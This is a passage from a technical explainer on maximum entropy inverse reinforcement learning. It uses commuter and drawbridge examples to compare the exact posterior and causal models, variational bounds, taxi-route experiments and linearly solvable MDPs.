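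A concave objective can still have many best-fitting weights, or no finite ones. If two features always change together, as euros and minutes do on the commuter's three routes, the objective is flat in one direction and many weights fit equally well. If the driver had taken the free route on all ten trips, every increase in θ would raise the likelihood, so no finite value would fit best. Ziebart and colleagues used exponentiated gradient descent, which tends to keep weights small. They justify this with Dudík and Schapire's result that allowing bounded errors in the measured averages is equivalent to penalising the absolute size of the weights.

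The curvature also determines the precision of the estimate. In the toll example, the variance of the number of tolls at the optimum is 0.404, so ten trips give a standard error of about 1/√(10 × 0.404), or 0.50. An approximate 95% interval for θ runs from 0.1 to 2.0. The driver probably dislikes tolls, but ten trips give only a rough estimate of how much.

The gradient formula also works when the reward is not linear. In *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wulfmeier, Ondrúška and Posner, 2015), the reward is the output of a neural network. The derivative of the objective with respect to a state's reward is the number of times the demonstrator visits that state minus the expected number of visits under the model. Wulfmeier and colleagues backpropagate this difference through the network. A linear reward is the special case of a single-layer network. With more layers, the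 objective is generally no longer concave in the network's weights, so gradient ascent is not guaranteed to reach a global maximum.

### Computing the gradient forwards and backwards

The gradient requires the probability that the model visits each state and takes each action. The backward messages β supply half of this, the chance that the remaining steps earn their labels. The other half is a *forward message* α_t(s), the probability that a random driver is in state s at step t and has earned every label so far. It starts as the distribution of the first state, and each later message follows from the one before:

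α_{t+1}(s′) = Σ_{s,a} α_t(s) · (1/|A|) · exp(r(s, a)) · p(s′ | s, a).

Multiplying the two messages gives the probability of visiting a state and taking an action, given all the labels:

p(s_t = s, a_t = a | O = 1) = α_t(s) · (1/|A|) · β_t(s, a) / Z.

In the two-turn example, the forward message is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 for town and 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 for the ring road. The backward messages are 0.2 and 0.7. The products are 0.08 and 0.175, which again sum to Z = 0.255. Dividing by Z gives 31% for town and 69% for the ring road, as before.

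One round of fitting therefore consists of a backward pass, a forward pass and a small change to φ, after which the messages must be recomputed in the next round. In their forward pass, Ziebart and colleagues instead turn the backward messages into a policy and follow it from the starting state. The two calculations agree when transitions are deterministic and trips have a fixed length, but they need not agree when transitions are random.

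The backward messages also explain why Levine can use the probabilities of single actions instead of whole trajectories. He maximises the sum of log p(a_t | s_t, O = 1) over all recorded steps. Each of these probabilities is β_t(s_t, a_t) / (|A| β_t(s_t)), and with deterministic transitions the numerator contains the next state's message, β_{t+1}(s_{t+1}). That message cancels with the denominator of the following step. After all the cancellations, the product is

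exp(R(τ)) / (|A|^T β_1(s_1)),

which is the probability of the whole trajectory from its starting state. If demonstrations start in different places, each has its own marginal likelihood β_1(s_1). A record of real trips also has many destinations, and each pair of start and destination needs its own value of Z, although all of them share the same φ.

These passes take much less computation than listing every trajectory. Snoswell and colleagues show that when trips vary in length, a direct version of the algorithm takes time proportional to the square of the longest trip's length. They reduce this to time proportional to the length itself by adding an artificial waiting state, which makes all recorded trips equally long, and adjusting the rewards so that the fitted distribution doesn't change. In their grid-world tests, this made the program about 10 times faster on a 4-by-4 grid and about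 100 times faster on an 8-by-8 grid.

*Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) speeds up the backward pass in another way. The usual method starts with a message of 1 at the destination and 0 elsewhere, so information takes many rounds to spread across a large map. The paper's method starts each message at exp(R) for the best route to the destination, which a standard shortest-path algorithm finds quickly. The correct message in this model is a sum over all routes, including the best one, so the starting value is closer to the correct value and never above it.

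### Taxi drivers and larger road networks

Ziebart and colleagues' 2008 experiment with Pittsburgh taxis was, as far as they knew, the largest application of inverse reinforcement learning at the time. They divided more than 3,000 hours of driving into about 13,000 trips and discarded roughly 30% that were too short, too circular or too noisy. They trained on a fifth of the remaining trips and tested on the rest. They modeled each trip's destination as a state with no further costs and used a single set of weights for all trips.

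They compared the model with three alternatives. The first predicts the fastest route. The second, maximum margin planning, looks for weights that make the demonstrated route score better than the others by a clear margin. The third is the turn-by-turn model, which they evaluated using both its most probable route and the route with the best total score under its weights.

| Model | Distance matched | Trips at least 90% matched | Average log-probability |
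|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.4% | 43.1% | – |
| Maximum margin planning | 75.3% | 46.6% | – |
| Turn by turn, most probable route | 77.3% | 50.4% | −7.91 |
| Turn by turn, cheapest route | 77.7% | 50.8% | – |
| Maximum entropy | 78.8% | 53.0% | −6.85 |

The last column is most relevant to the probability model, because the other two test only a single predicted route. A difference of 1.06 in average log-probability means the maximum entropy model typically gave the driver's actual route nearly three times the probability that the turn-by-turn model did. But Ziebart and colleagues fitted their model over a class of reasonably good routes instead of all possible routes. If they also calculated the log-probabilities within that class, some of the difference comes from spreading the probability over fewer routes.

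Results from later studies on other road networks are less clear. Snoswell and colleagues used 19,359 usable taxi trips from Porto, on a network of 292,604 road segments. Their exact algorithm predicted routes better than always choosing the shortest path. The algorithm published in 2008 had a distance match about a tenth of the shortest path's, and a model with random weights did similarly badly. This is evidence against the 2008 algorithm more than against the maximum entropy model, since the exact algorithm fits the same model and did best.

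The Google Maps study, on a road graph with 200 million states, found almost no difference between the maximum entropy and turn-by-turn models. In a selection of metropolitan areas, with a linear reward, each predicted the driver's exact route on 45.2% of car trips, compared with 40.3% for the fastest route. The turn-by-turn model gave the actual routes higher probability, with an average negative log-likelihood of 3.93 against 4.44 (lower is better). With a richer reward that included a neural network, the models reached 50.1% and 49.9%, and the maximum entropy model had the slightly better likelihood. Improving the reward helped predictions far more than the choice between the two models. All these trips were by people using the app for navigation, so some of them were presumably following a suggested route.

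Transport researchers fit much the same model under the name *recursive logit*. In it, a traveller chooses one road segment after another, and each choice includes a random shock. Tran, Bui and Mai (2026), in *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice*, explain that under suitable assumptions recursive logit uses the same soft Bellman recursion as maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning. They warn that a reward can reproduce current behaviour without credibly forecasting how people would respond to a new toll or a closed road, and they find that evidence from interventions is still limited. In the toll example, the fitted model predicts that doubling every toll would raise the free route's share from 68% to 88%, but the ten recorded trips can't test that prediction because they all took place at the old prices.

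## What changes when the environment is random?

When chance affects a trip, conditioning on the labels selects for good luck as well as good choices. Suppose the commuter has two ways across a river. The ring road always takes the same time, and a trip on it gets its label with probability 0.5. The other route crosses a drawbridge that is up half the time, and the driver can't see the bridge before choosing. A trip by this route gets its label with probability 1 if the bridge is down and 0.01 if it is up. As before, 400 drivers choose at random.

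| Trip | Drivers | Chance of label | Drivers with label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring road | 200 | 0.5 | 100 |
| Bridge, down | 100 | 1 | 100 |
| Bridge, up | 100 | 0.01 | 1 |

Of the 201 drivers with a label, 101 (50.2%) took the bridge, and 100 of those found it down. The bridge was therefore down for 99% of the labelled drivers who took it, although it is down only half the time for everyone who drives to it. The drivers had no influence over the bridge. The rate is higher among labelled drivers because the selection dropped almost everyone who drove to the bridge and found it up.

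This correctly describes the 201 drivers, but it is a poor model of a commuter who has to choose without knowing whether the bridge will be up or down. The ring road has a reward of −0.69. The bridge has a reward of 0 when it is down and −4.61 when it is up, for an average of −2.30. If the commuter's choice probabilities are proportional to the exponential of the average reward, the ring road has a weight of 0.5 and the bridge has a weight of 0.1, so the commuter takes the bridge on 16.7% of mornings.

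The two percentages come from two models. The *exact posterior model* conditions everything, including chance events, on the labels. In the *causal model*, only the policy depends on the reward, and chance events keep their actual probabilities. The two models are identical when transitions are deterministic, so the distinction has not mattered until now.

### Where the optimism comes from

With random transitions, the backward message has to average over the possible next states:

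β_t(s, a) = exp(r(s, a)) · Σ_{s′} p(s′ | s, a) β_{t+1}(s′).

Taking logarithms gives the soft value

Q_t(s, a) = r(s, a) + log E[exp(V_{t+1}(s′))],

where ordinary reinforcement learning would have r(s, a) + E[V_{t+1}(s′)]. Levine calls the resulting values optimistic, because a single very good outcome can dominate the average of exponentials even when other likely outcomes are terrible. If we treat the position of the bridge as the next state, the bridge's value is log(0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.01) = −0.68 instead of −2.30. That is slightly better than the ring road's −0.69.

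Bayes' rule also gives the odds of each chance event after conditioning:

p(s′ | s, a, O = 1) = p(s′ | s, a) β_{t+1}(s′) / Σ_{s″} p(s″ | s, a) β_{t+1}(s″).

Conditioning on optimality reweights the probability of each next state in proportion to the chance that all later optimality variables equal 1 from that state. If the starting state is random, its probabilities change in the same way. When only one next state is possible, its probability stays at 1.

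The term log E[exp(V)] is larger than E[V] unless every possible next state has the same value. For small differences in value,

log E[exp(V)] ≈ E[V] + Var(V)/2,

so the exact posterior model in effect pays a bonus for uncertainty about how good the outcome will be. Another way to write the same quantity shows what the bonus assumes:

log E_p[exp(V)] = max_q { E_q[V] − KL(q ‖ p) }.

Here p is the real distribution of next states and q is any other distribution. The formula describes a driver who can change the odds that the bridge is lowered, with a penalty equal to the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the real odds. Raising the chance of a lowered bridge from 50% to 99% incurs a penalty of 0.64 and leaves an expected loss of 0.05, which together give the value of −0.68. This is Levine's interpretation of the exact model. Some agents do have such control, and linearly solvable decision problems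 include it by definition, but a commuter can't change the odds that a drawbridge is lowered.

How much this matters depends on the size of the rewards. The table gives the probability of taking the bridge when we multiply every reward by the same number.

| Multiplier | Exact posterior model | Causal model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 46.6% | 46.0% |
| 1 | 50.2% | 16.7% |
| 2 | 66.7% | 3.8% |
| 10 | 99.8% | less than 0.001% |

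When rewards are small, the two models nearly agree, which explains why Levine and Koltun could bring their objective closer to average performance by reducing costs to a tenth. As rewards grow, the causal model approaches the policy with the best expected reward, while the exact model approaches the policy with the best possible outcome, however unlikely that outcome is. Levine's remark that the solution approaches standard optimal control as the temperature falls is therefore true of the causal model, but not of the exact model when transitions are random.

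### What the exact model infers from a careful driver

We can also estimate rewards from the commuter's behavior. Suppose the commuter follows the causal model with the rewards above and, over a very long record, takes the ring road on 10 of every 12 mornings, finds the bridge lowered on one and finds it raised on one. We fix the rewards for the ring road and the lowered bridge at their true values and estimate only the reward for a raised bridge. Let w be the exponential of that reward.

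In the exact model, the message for taking the bridge is 0.5 + 0.5w, and for the ring road it is 0.5. Since w can't be negative, the predicted share of bridge trips can't fall below one half. The model therefore can't reproduce a commuter who takes the bridge on one morning in six, however large the penalty for a raised bridge.

| Method of fitting | Estimated reward, bridge up | Predicted bridge trips |
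|---|---|---|
| True values | −4.61 | 16.7% |
| Causal model | −4.61 | 16.7% |
| Exact model, whole trajectories | −1.70 | 54.2% |
| Exact model, actions only | −∞ | 50.0% |

The last two rows differ because the probability of a trajectory in the exact model is a product of action probabilities and altered transition probabilities. With deterministic transitions, fitting the actions and fitting whole trajectories gave the same answer, but here the two objectives conflict. Fitting the actions alone raises the penalty without limit, yet the bridge never becomes unattractive. Fitting whole trajectories also has to account for how often the bridge was up. With the true reward, the exact model predicts a raised bridge on only one trip in 201, whereas the record has one in 12. The fit closes that gap by lowering the penalty for a raised bridge, which makes the predicted behaviour even more reckless.

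If we let all three rewards vary, the exact model fits the record perfectly, but for the wrong reason. It keeps the ring road at −0.69 and assigns −2.30 to the bridge in either position. Chance events occur in the record at their real odds, and the formula for the altered odds reproduces the real ones only if every possible next state has the same value. A perfect fit therefore always implies a demonstrator who doesn't care how chance events turn out.

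The error would show up if, for example, the city repaired the bridge so that it always stayed down. With the true rewards, the commuter would then take it on two mornings out of three, but the fitted exact model would still predict one in six. The causal model avoids this mistake, but it can't identify the two rewards separately. Any two that average −2.30 fit equally well, because the choices of a commuter who never sees the bridge in advance depend only on that average. Separating the rewards would require other data, such as choices on days with different odds.

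### Holding the dynamics fixed

The causal model is more than an ad hoc repair, because it follows from a standard approximation in statistics. *Variational inference* replaces a distribution that is hard to use with the closest member of a simpler family. Here the family contains the trajectory distributions that some policy π could actually produce:

q(τ) = p(s_1) Π_t π(a_t | s_t) p(s_{t+1} | s_t, a_t).

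The marginal likelihood is an average over the reference distribution p0, and we can rewrite it as an average over q:

log Z = log E_q[ p0(τ) exp(R(τ)) / q(τ) ] ≥ E_q[ R(τ) + log p0(τ) − log q(τ) ].

The inequality is the one that made the exact model optimistic, namely that the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms. Since p0 and q contain the same transition probabilities, these cancel. With |A| actions in every state, what remains is

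L(π, φ) = E_π[ Σ_t ( r_φ(s_t, a_t) − log π(a_t | s_t) ) ] − T log |A|.

This is a *variational lower bound* on log Z. Under the real dynamics, it equals the policy's expected reward plus its entropy, minus a constant.

For the commuter, a policy that tosses a coin between the two routes gives a bound of −1.50. Always taking the ring road gives −1.39. The best policy takes the bridge one time in six and gives −1.20, which is log 0.3. The true value of log Z is log 0.5025, or −0.69. The remaining gap of 0.52 is the divergence from q to the exact posterior, and no policy can close it, because no policy can keep the bridge down 99% of the time. (Levine states the bound only up to an additive constant. Without the constant, the best value would be log 0.6, which is above log Z, so the constant matters when we compare the two numbers, though not when we choose a policy.)

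To find the best policy in a longer problem, we again work backwards. At the last step, the contribution of state s to the bound is

Σ_a π(a | s) [ r(s, a) − log π(a | s) − log |A| ] = V_T(s) − KL(π ‖ π*),

where V_T(s) is the logarithm of the average of exp(r(s, a)) over actions, and π*(a | s) is proportional to exp(r(s, a)). The divergence is zero when π = π*, so this is the best choice and V_T(s) is the best achievable value. One step earlier, an action contributes its own reward plus the expected value of V_T at the next state. The policy has no influence on which of the possible next states occurs, so we take an ordinary average. Repeating the argument gives

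Q_t(s, a) = r(s, a) + E[V_{t+1}(s′)],

while the formulas for V_t(s) and the policy stay as they were. The only difference from the exact model is that E[V] has replaced log E[exp(V)]. The soft maximum over actions stays, because the agent does choose those.

This result depends on the direction of the divergence. The bound minimises the divergence from q to the exact posterior. If we keep the dynamics fixed but minimise the divergence from the posterior to q instead, the best policy has the same action probabilities as the posterior, and the commuter takes the bridge 50.2% of the time. Under the real odds, that policy earns −1.502 on average, slightly less than the −1.498 from tossing a coin. Fixing the dynamics is therefore not enough to remove the optimism. The approximation must also penalise a policy for outcomes that occur in reality but almost never in the posterior, and only minimising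 the divergence from q to the posterior does this.

Tolpin's alternative to the labels also yields 16.7% in this example, because it too averages over chance events before taking the exponential.

### Maximum causal entropy

Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, reached the same policy without a variational bound or optimality variables. They started from the information that a decision-maker has at each moment. The conditional entropy of actions given states treats the whole sequence of states as known, including states that come after the action. Their *causal entropy* conditions each action only on the past and present:

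H(A ‖ S) = Σ_t H(A_t | S_1, …, S_t, A_1, …, A_{t−1}).

They then looked for the policy with the highest causal entropy among those that match the demonstrator's average features, taking the dynamics as given. The recursion above solves this problem, with the reward weights as Lagrange multipliers.

The paper supports this choice with a guarantee about a prediction game. A forecaster predicts each action from what has happened so far, and its loss is −log of the probability it gave to the actual action. An adversary picks the demonstrator's policy from all those with the observed average features. The maximum causal entropy policy is the forecast with the smallest worst-case loss. Ziebart and colleagues point out that this guarantee is lost if one maximises another entropy and then averages over future states, which is how they describe the 2008 taxi paper's treatment of random transitions.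 The guarantee requires the forecaster to know the real dynamics, but all the models discussed here also assume known dynamics.

In *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Gleave and Toyer (2022) give a related reason to avoid ordinary entropy. The entropy of a whole trajectory splits into two parts:

H(states and actions) = Σ_t H(S_{t+1} | S_t, A_t) + H(A ‖ S).

The first part measures the randomness of the environment, so a policy can raise the total by choosing actions with unpredictable results. If all rewards are zero, maximising total entropy makes the commuter take the bridge two times out of three, only because the bridge has two possible outcomes and the ring road has one. The exact posterior model has a different flaw. With zero rewards, it correctly predicts the bridge half the time, and it is too optimistic only when some outcomes are better than others.

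Ziebart and colleagues tested their method on a simulated helicopter with linear dynamics and random disturbances. They generated five flights of 100 steps each by adding noise to the actions of an optimal hovering controller, learned a cost function from the flights and computed the optimal controller for that cost. Under the true cost, this controller always did at least as well as the demonstrations and often better. Maximum margin planning, the method they compared it with, did poorly because no cost function made the noisy flights optimal. These results are good evidence that the method can learn from imperfect demonstrators, but they provide little evidence about optimism because the experiment did not include the exact posterior model.

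The two models do differ in problems like this one. Suppose the value of ending up a distance x from the target is −cx²/2, and the pilot aims for a distance m but random gusts with variance σ² push the helicopter away from it. Then

E[V] = −cm²/2 − cσ²/2,

log E[exp(V)] = −cm² / (2(1 + cσ²)) − ½ log(1 + cσ²).

In the causal model the gusts only subtract a constant, so the pilot should aim exactly as in still air. In the exact model they also reduce the penalty for aiming off target, halving it when cσ² = 1. Conditioning on success makes it likely that a gust will push the helicopter back into place, so careful aim matters less.

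Both models take the odds of chance events as known. Kandemir and Çelikok (2026), in *What Information Buys in Active Inference*, study agents that have to learn those odds, and cite earlier work which found that control as inference explores too little because it ignores uncertainty about them. In their analysis, an agent using control as inference can, on some problems, fall short of the optimal policy by an amount that grows in proportion to the number of episodes. Methods such as K-learning do better by adding a term for what the agent doesn't yet know. Using expected values corrects the treatment of risk but doesn't add this term. If a newcomer to the city tries the bridge to find out how often it is up, either model would treat that choice as evidence that the newcomer prefers the bridge.

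### Which way the bound points in reward learning

Levine describes reward learning in the causal model as "optimizing the variational lower bound with respect to the reward parameters". If "optimizing" means maximising L over both the reward and the policy, we get the degenerate fit again. In the labelled model L can't exceed zero, and it reaches zero when every reward is zero and the policy is random.

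The reason is that log Z enters the likelihood with a minus sign:

log p(τ | O = 1, φ) = log p0(τ) + R(τ) − log Z(φ) ≤ log p0(τ) + R(τ) − L(π, φ).

A lower bound on log Z is an *upper* bound on the log-likelihood. The tightest upper bound comes from the policy that makes L as large as possible, so learning has to solve

max_φ min_π { average of R_φ(τ) over the demonstrations − L(π, φ) }.

The policy raises L, and the reward parameters increase the gap between the demonstrations and L. Gleave and Toyer derive the same problem with the signs reversed, as a minimum over reward weights of a maximum over policies. Adversarial training methods use this structure but replace the best policy with a partly trained one.

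Maximising an upper bound on the log-likelihood is normally a bad idea, because raising the bound guarantees nothing about the log-likelihood itself. Most variational methods instead maximise a lower bound, which guarantees that the log-likelihood is at least that high. In the bridge example, with the true rewards, the upper bound on the average log-probability of a trip is −0.57, while the exact model's value is −1.08. The two also peak at different rewards for a raised bridge. The bound is highest at −4.61, the true value, while the exact model's likelihood is highest at −1.70, where the average log-probability is −0.92.

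The procedure nevertheless works, because the upper bound is itself the likelihood of another model. For the optimal policy in the causal model,

log π(a_t | s_t) = r(s_t, a_t) + E[V_{t+1}(s′) | s_t, a_t] − V_t(s_t) − log |A|.

Add this up over the steps of a trajectory and average over demonstrations. If the data follow the true dynamics, the average of V_{t+1} at the states that actually occurred equals the average of its expected value, so each step's expected next value cancels with the value subtracted at the following step. Only the first value survives, and its average is the optimised bound L*(φ). Therefore

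E[ Σ_t log π(a_t | s_t) ] = E[R(τ)] − L*(φ) − T log |A|.

The expected log-probability of the demonstrated actions equals the expected reward minus the optimised bound, up to a constant. With Levine's version of the bound, which omits the constant, the two sides are exactly equal. For the commuter, the right-hand side is −0.961 + 1.204 − 0.693 = −0.451. Computing the left-hand side from the choice probabilities of 5/6 and 1/6 gives the same number.

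So Levine's remark is correct if "optimizing" means finding this saddle point. The method is best understood as exact maximum likelihood for the causal model, rather than approximate maximum likelihood for the exact posterior model. On the second reading, the gap of 0.52 between the bound and log Z would be an error to reduce, but reducing it would require letting the bridge's odds change, which would bring back the optimism.

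When the reward is linear in φ, L is a linear function of φ plus a constant for any fixed policy. L* is the maximum of these functions over all policies, so it is convex and the learning objective is concave. The objective's gradient is the average features of the demonstrations minus those of the current optimal policy under the real dynamics. Gleave and Toyer's algorithm alternates between computing that policy exactly and taking one gradient step.

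Gleave and Toyer write that the original entropy problem generally isn't convex, while Ziebart and colleagues write that it is. Their conclusions differ because they use different variables. Expected features involve products of the action probabilities at successive steps, which makes the problem non-convex in the separate probabilities. Ziebart and colleagues instead use the products themselves as variables, and expected features are linear in those.

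In a short record, the identity between the two objectives holds only approximately, because good and bad luck may not balance. Suppose the commuter takes the bridge on 2 of 12 mornings and finds it down both times. Matching the raw averages requires a model in which the commuter never meets a raised bridge. Under the real odds, this means never taking the bridge, so the estimated penalty grows without limit. Fitting the log-probabilities of the actions still gives −4.61, because it uses only the commuter's choices, not whether the bridge was up. Ziebart and colleagues address this problem by calculating the demonstrator's average features from the known dynamics as well. Both objectives are better than matching raw averages for short records in a random environment.

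### The case for the exact model

Snoswell and colleagues defend the exact posterior model as the distribution that stays closest to the environment's dynamics while matching the demonstrator's average features. But their minimisation penalises departures from the dynamics without forbidding them, so it ranges over all distributions of trajectories, including ones where the bridge is down 99% of the time.

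Suppose we minimise the same divergence from p0, with the same feature averages, but only over distributions that some policy could produce in the real environment. The transition terms then cancel, the divergence becomes T log |A| minus the causal entropy, and minimising it gives the causal model. The two models therefore share an objective and differ only in whether chance events may depart from their known probabilities. There is no good reason to allow such departures when the demonstrator can't influence those events and nobody has filtered the record.

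Snoswell and colleagues also show that the original 2008 algorithm doesn't compute the exact model's expected features when transitions are random, and they say its authors confirmed this. Their own algorithm computes them by multiplying forward and backward messages. For the raised bridge, this gives a probability of 1/201, the same as the count of drivers. The 2008 algorithm instead follows its policy under the real dynamics.

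Their proof uses an environment in which every action leads to every state with equal probability. The 2008 algorithm then predicts equal numbers of visits to all states, whatever the reward, whereas the exact model predicts more visits to better states. For example, with two states whose rewards have exponentials of 1 and 0.5, the exact model predicts the better state two times out of three. The proof is valid, but the example is a poor argument for the exact model. The agent has no influence over where it goes, so we would observe equal numbers of visits, which the causal model also predicts.

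The experiments are more favourable. Snoswell and colleagues tested how well their algorithm recovers a known reward in three small problems, two of which have random transitions. They generated demonstrations from an optimal policy, learned a reward from them and computed the optimal policy for that reward. They then measured how much less true value this policy achieved than the original optimal policy, summed over all states. This loss fell as the number of demonstrations increased. They also compared their algorithm with two versions of the original one in FrozenLake, a 16-state grid where a player crosses slippery ice to reach a goal without falling into a hole. Each algorithm learned from 50 demonstrations, and they repeated the test 50 times.

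| Algorithm | Loss of true value | Log-likelihood of demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 55.2 ± 18.3 | −133 ± 7.8 |
| Original, 2008 | 634.0 ± 0.0 | −336 ± 31.2 |
| Original, revised 2010 | 596.7 ± 3.9 | −365 ± 33.0 |

Exact gradients cut lost value more than tenfold, which is enough to show that they are worth computing if one uses this model. The likelihoods are weaker evidence, because the exact algorithm maximises likelihood. The results don't show that the exact model is better than the causal one, because the experiment didn't include the causal model. The paper's larger study of taxi trips in Porto can't show this either, because its road network has deterministic transitions, where the two models coincide. Lost value also doesn't penalise any optimism in the exact model's predictions of behaviour, because it is computed from the ordinary optimal policy for the learned reward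 under the real dynamics.

The FrozenLake experiment shows when the exact model is appropriate. Even with many demonstrations, the loss of value didn't fall to zero. Snoswell and colleagues traced this to the demonstrations, because even an optimal player reaches the goal in only about 82% of episodes. When they kept only the successful episodes, the loss fell to 0.0 ± 0.0.

The bridge example suggests why. In the unfiltered record, players fall into holes at the real rate, and the exact model can fit that many falls only by treating the holes as less bad. Removing the failures leaves a record in which luck is better than average, as it was for the 201 drivers with a label. Many real collections of demonstrations are filtered in this way. People who record a robot task usually throw away the failed attempts, and a collection of successful rescues contains few of the gambles that went wrong.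 For such data, the exact model's altered odds may describe the record better than the real odds do, whereas the causal model would wrongly infer a preference for risk.

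## When is this the same as inverse control in a linearly solvable problem?

The exact posterior model describes an agent that can change the odds of chance events but is penalized for doing so. Todorov defined a class of control problems in which the agent has this ability, called *linearly solvable Markov decision processes* (LMDPs). Dvijotham and Todorov (2010) claimed in *Inverse Optimal Control with Linearly-Solvable MDPs* that maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning recovers the costs in a problem of this class. Whether this is true depends on how much control the agent has over chance events and how many ways there are out of each state.

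### Choosing the next state directly

In an LMDP the agent has no list of actions. In each state s it chooses a probability distribution u(s′ | s) for the next state. Without any control, the state follows the *passive dynamics* p(s′ | s). Each step costs

q(s) + KL(u(· | s) ‖ p(· | s)).

The first term is a state cost, which Dvijotham and Todorov require to be zero or more. The second is a penalty for changing the passive dynamics. This penalty is infinite for any transition that is impossible under the passive dynamics, so the agent can only use transitions that are already possible, though it can make rare ones common.

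Let v(s) be the lowest expected cost from state s onwards, and let z(s) = exp(−v(s)), the *desirability* of the state. Todorov (2014), in *Linearly-Solvable Stochastic Optimal Control Problems*, finds the best u by rewriting the quantity that the agent minimises:

q(s) + E_u[ log( u(s′ | s) / (p(s′ | s) z(s′)) ) ] = q(s) − log E_p[z(s′)] + KL(u ‖ u*),

where u*(s′ | s) = p(s′ | s) z(s′) / E_p[z(s′)]. The divergence is zero when u = u*, so u* is the optimal control. The other two terms give

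z(s) = exp(−q(s)) Σ_{s′} p(s′ | s) z(s′).

This equation is linear in z, which gives the class its name. An ordinary Bellman equation is nonlinear because it contains a maximum over actions, or a minimum if it uses costs.

Combining the last two formulas, the optimal agent moves from s to s′ with probability exp(−q(s)) p(s′ | s) z(s′) / z(s). If we multiply these probabilities along a trajectory, each z(s′) cancels with the denominator of the following step. At the final state z is exp(−q), so the product is

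p*(τ) = p(τ) exp(−Σ q) / z(start),

where p(τ) is the trajectory's probability under the passive dynamics. The exact posterior model has the same form, p0(τ) exp(R(τ)) / Z. Kappen, Gómez and Opper (2009), in *Optimal control as a graphical model inference problem*, get there in one step, by writing the agent's total cost as a single divergence between its own trajectory distribution and p(τ) exp(−Σ q). The lowest achievable cost is −log Z.

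The drawbridge makes a small LMDP, in which the passive dynamics are those of a driver who chooses at random.

| Outcome | Passive probability | State cost | Optimal probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring road | 50% | 0.69 | 49.8% |
| Bridge, down | 25% | 0 | 49.8% |
| Bridge, up | 25% | 4.61 | 0.5% |

The optimal probabilities match the shares among the 201 labelled drivers. The expected state cost is 0.37 and the control cost is 0.32, for a total of 0.69, which equals −log Z.

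### Counting a state and an action as one state

If we treat each pair (s, a) as a single state, the exact posterior model is always an LMDP. Under the passive dynamics, the environment picks the next state and the agent then picks an action at random, so a pair (s′, a′) follows (s, a) with probability p(s′ | s, a)/|A|. The cost of a pair is −r(s, a). The linear equation becomes

z_t(s, a) = exp(r(s, a)) Σ_{s′} p(s′ | s, a) · (1/|A|) Σ_{a′} z_{t+1}(s′, a′).

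This recursion is the same as the one for the backward messages, and both start from exp(r(s, a)) at the last step, so z_t(s, a) = β_t(s, a). To get Z, we add a starting state with q = 0, from which the passive dynamics draw the first state and a random action. The desirability of this starting state is the average of the first messages, which is Z. The sign restrictions also agree, because q ≥ 0 is equivalent to r ≤ 0.

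The proof holds for any transitions, random ones included, but the optimal control is

u*(s′, a′ | s, a) = p(s′ | s, a, O = 1) · p(a′ | s′, O = 1).

The first factor contains the altered odds of chance events. Only an agent that can bend chance could carry out this control.

In *Entropy Regularized Reinforcement Learning Using Large Deviation Theory*, Arriojas, Adamczyk and colleagues (2021) use the same pairs and interpret a label of 1 as surviving a step. The process survives each step with probability exp(βr), where β scales the rewards, and otherwise enters an absorbing state. Conditioning on every label being 1 therefore means conditioning on survival throughout the trajectory. Over long trajectories, each extra step multiplies the chance of survival by nearly the same factor, the largest eigenvalue of the matrix with entries exp(βr(s, a)) p(s′ | s, a) π(a′ | s′), where π is the policy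 before conditioning. The matching eigenvector gives the policy after conditioning.

Arriojas and colleagues present this as a linear solution for more general decision problems than the earlier special class, and Adamczyk, Kamoski and Kulkarni (2026), in *Maximum Entropy Exploration Without the Rollouts*, call it an extension of Todorov's framework. However, if state-action pairs are treated as states, their eigenvalue equation is the one that Dvijotham and Todorov give for an LMDP that runs forever and minimises average cost. The drawback of redefining states this way is that the agent also controls the environment. Arriojas and colleagues acknowledge this and derive how the dynamics must change when transitions are random. Adamczyk and colleagues, who use the eigenvectors to find policies that visit every state and action as evenly as possible, assume deterministic dynamics from the start.

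### When the agent could be a real driver

Levine turns the graphical model into an LMDP either by averaging out the actions or by identifying each action with a next state, and he treats the two methods as equivalent. If rewards depend only on states, both give the same probabilities for sequences of states. But they make different assumptions about the agent. Averaging over a random driver's actions gives the passive probabilities in the drawbridge table without assuming that the driver can control the bridge. Identifying actions with next states assumes that a commuter can choose "bridge, down".

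A real agent can choose its next state under three conditions. Transitions must be deterministic, each action must lead to a different next state, and rewards must depend only on the state. A distribution over actions is then also a distribution over next states, and random actions make the passive dynamics uniform, so

KL(u ‖ p) = log |A| − H(π(· | s)),

where H is the entropy of the policy in state s. Adding the state costs −r(s) and summing over the trajectory gives exactly −L, the variational lower bound with its sign reversed. Minimising cost in the LMDP is therefore the same as maximising the bound. The exact posterior model and the causal model coincide when transitions are deterministic, so the LMDP predicts the same behaviour as both.

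Gleave and Toyer prove part of this starting from the causal model, which they show reduces to the path formula exp(R(τ))/Z when transitions are deterministic and the starting state is fixed. *Hierarchy through Composition with Linearly Solvable Markov Decision Processes* (2016) gives the same two interpretations of an LMDP in general terms: the chosen probabilities are either the agent's dynamics or a stochastic policy over deterministic actions.

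With random transitions the agreement ends. For the drawbridge, an LMDP over ordinary states shares the exact model's optimism.

Kappen and colleagues' block-stacking problem breaks the condition that each action lead to a different next state. The agent picks a location on a ring and moves a block from there to the left, to the right or not at all. With four locations that each hold a block, there are 12 choices. Eight move a block, each with a different result, and four change nothing. Choosing uniformly at random therefore leaves the blocks in place a third of the time, whereas a uniform distribution over the nine possible next states would give this outcome a probability of one ninth. The LMDP gives the right probabilities for states if its passive dynamics assign one third to staying in place and one twelfth to each of the other next states, which is how Kappen and colleagues define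 theirs. It still can't distinguish between the four ways of doing nothing.

Rewards that depend on the action need a different repair. In *Linearly Solvable Optimal Control*, Dvijotham and Todorov (2012) put such rewards into the passive dynamics, making the passive probability of each next state proportional to exp(r(s, a)). The state cost is then minus the logarithm of the sum of these exponentials, or of their average if we keep the labelled model's factor 1/|A|. In the two-turn example, the first turn has label chances of 0.8 and 0.5. The passive dynamics turn left with probability 0.8/1.3, or 61.5%, and the starting state costs −log 0.65. The desirability of the start is

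0.65 × (0.615 × 0.2 + 0.385 × 0.7) = 0.255,

the same Z as before.

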